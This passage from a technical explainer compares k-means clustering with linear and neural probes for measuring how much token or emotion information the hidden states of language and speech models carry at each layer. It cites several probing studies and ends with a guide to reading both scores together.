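The bound gets tighter as the probe's predictions approach the true probabilities. The held-out estimate for k-means is the same bound for a probe that sees only the cluster number, so the analyst can compare the two values directly if both are computed on the same occurrences. If the linear probe's bound is 6 bits and the held-out cluster estimate is 4 bits, the linear probe recovers 2 more bits about the token than the probe that sees only the cluster number.

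Liu, Yeh and Glass (2024), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Learning of Speech Representation from a Mutual Information Perspective*, applied the bound to phones in speech models. They trained a linear probe and a three-layer neural network on the last layer of each model, with these results in bits:

| Model | Linear probe, 12 layers | Neural probe, 12 layers | Linear probe, 24 layers | Neural probe, 24 layers |
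|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 3.50 | 3.52 | 3.81 | 3.87 |
| HuBERT | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.85 | 3.90 |
| WavLM | 3.80 | 3.82 | 3.87 | 3.94 |
| DinoSR | 3.83 | 3.89 | – | – |

The neural probe recovered at most 0.07 bits more than the linear probe, so the linear probe could read nearly everything that either could. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs, and the variance between runs was negligible. Models with higher bounds generally made fewer errors in speech recognition. The last layer of the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 scored only 0.23 bits lower than HuBERT's, although Pasad and colleagues had found that models like wav2vec 2.0 have less phone information in their top layers than in their middle ones.

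The bound depends on the probe's confidence as well as its accuracy. With two equally frequent tokens, a probe that is right 90% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.999 has a cross-entropy of 0.998 bits, so the bound is almost zero. If the probe gave the same choices a probability of 0.9, the bound would be 0.53 bits.

Cosine scores cause the opposite problem. They lie between −1 and 1, so if the probe converts them into probabilities without first multiplying them by a scale factor, it can't give any token a high probability. With 128,000 token types, the correct one could get at most 0.006%. The cross-entropy would be at least 14 bits, and the bound would be useless even if the probe picked the correct token every time.

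### Probe curves are not flat either

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify tokens from the full vocabulary. Each layer's probe was a linear map with a constant term, and they scored every vocabulary entry by the cosine between its input embedding and the map's output. The models included pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was highest in the earliest layers and lowest around the middle, then partly recovered before falling again near the top.

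If these models meet the conditions of the injectivity results, their true information about the token is the same at every layer. The dip in the middle then shows that the token became harder to recover with a linear map. A linear probe's curve can therefore fall without any loss of information, because the probe also measures how accessible that information is. Results also differ between studies. For OPT, Wang, Ding and Zou's decoders did worst at the lowest layer, where these probes did best.

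K-means and linear probes fail under different conditions:

| Condition | K-means estimate | Linear probe on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| Context varies more than the token | can miss the token | unaffected if the token has its own direction |
| One direction of the states is stretched | can change | unchanged, if training is thorough and nothing penalises large weights |
| Occurrences of a token form compact groups that no flat boundary separates | can find the token | can miss it |
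| Too little data | usually too high | usually too low |

As an example of the third row, suppose each state consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1, and the token is A if they have the same sign and B if they don't. Four clusters give the full 1 bit. The linear probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives both tokens a probability of one half everywhere, so its bound is 0 bits, though a neural probe could learn the rule.

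A probe also learns from the token labels, which k-means doesn't use, so it can find a direction that accounts for very little of the variation between states and that later layers may ignore. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from image models that count objects. By the middle layers, a linear probe could read the count from the state of a special summary token with over 90% accuracy. Yet replacing that state at those layers didn't change the model's answer, and only replacements in the final layers had an effect. High probe accuracy shows that information is available, but showing whether the model uses it requires an intervention of this kind.

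### Emotions that form no clusters

*Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, published in November 2026, applied both methods to the same states. The data were 36,308 Reddit comments with labels for 27 emotions and a neutral category. The researchers asked each of seven language models to identify the emotion in each comment and saved the state at the last position of the prompt.

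The k-means clusters matched the labels poorly. With 28 clusters, adjusted mutual information peaked at 0.17 to 0.21, depending on the model. The data divided most clearly into two clusters, which largely separated positive from negative emotions. Matching them to positive and negative comments gave a balanced accuracy of 78% to 84%.

Although the clustering was weak, the finer information was still present, and linear probes could recover many of the distinctions. The probes predicted the 28 categories with average F1 scores of 0.36 to 0.40, whereas always answering "neutral" would score about 0.02. When the models had to choose from the list of categories, none scored above 0.29.

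The labels are emotions, so the study provides no figure for token identity. Like token measurements on natural text, it is also weakened by uneven class sizes, because k-means gives most weight to the larger groups. There were 12,823 neutral comments and only 39 labelled "grief". The study's probes don't establish that every fine distinction survived, because they classified all 28 categories at once, and a probe can score well on average even if it can't separate fear from nervousness.

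### What grouping can still tell

The k-means curve is still meaningful, because large differences between states survive disturbances that destroy small ones. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to both numbers in the original two-axis example leaves the context clear but reduces the information about the token from 1 bit to about 0.49 bits. Without noise, exact mutual information is the same whether two states differ by 0.001 or by 10, but an analyst usually wants to distinguish these cases.

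Methods that compare states directly also depend on how the states are grouped. BERTScore rates a text by how similar its token states are to those of a reference text. Rizwan and colleagues used it to compare good summaries with misleading texts that reused many of the same words, and it rated the misleading text at least as highly in 64% of cases. Probing what the states contain could not have predicted this failure, because it depends on how much more similar the states become when texts share words.

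It is less clear whether a falling curve means the token is lost to the network itself. Attention and feed-forward layers begin with linear maps, which, like a trained probe, can amplify a small difference or remove a large one. But there is some evidence that clusters track something the network relies on. Among Tutek and Šnajder's classifiers, those with higher k-means scores lost more accuracy when equal weights replaced the learned attention.

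The separate nearest-neighbour test also supports the 2019 profile, since it produced curves of a similar shape without k-means. But that test relies on distances too, so it can't rule out that the token remained readable in directions where the states differ little.

### Combining the two scores

The most informative check is to compute both scores for each layer on the same held-out occurrences and divide both by H(T). The four possible combinations then have different meanings:

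| Cluster score | Probe score | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The token is easy to read and largely determines how the states are grouped. |
| Low | High | The token is easy to read, but other differences determine the groups. |
| High | Low | The states form groups by token that a linear map can't separate, or one of the measurements is faulty. |
| Low | Low | Neither method can read the token, which may be absent or encoded in a more complicated way. |

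If the cluster score falls across layers while the probe score stays high, the token has not been lost. The two-axis example shows this pattern, as does the November 2026 study for emotion labels. Brunner and colleagues' results suggest the same pattern for BERT, although their test was easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary and they did not measure a k-means score.

If the cluster score is high but the probe score is low, the first step is to check the measurements. Sparse counts can inflate the plug-in estimate, so both scores should come from held-out data. The probe may also need more training or better scaling of its scores. If the gap remains, a neural probe should be able to close it. There may be a real gap in the middle layers of large models. Osman and colleagues found that states of the same noun stayed almost perfectly grouped there in Qwen3-8B, while Rizwan and colleagues'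 linear probes did worst in the middle of the network. However, the two studies used different texts, and the nouns were a much smaller set than a full vocabulary, so only running both measurements on one model would show whether the gap is real.

When both scores are low, the next step is to train a neural probe. A high score would show that the token is still there, but a low one would be inconclusive because a stronger probe might succeed. In a left-to-right model, the injectivity results and collision tests suggest that the token's identity is still present, however hard it is to extract. At a masked position in an MLM, low scores may just mean that the context doesn't determine the original token.
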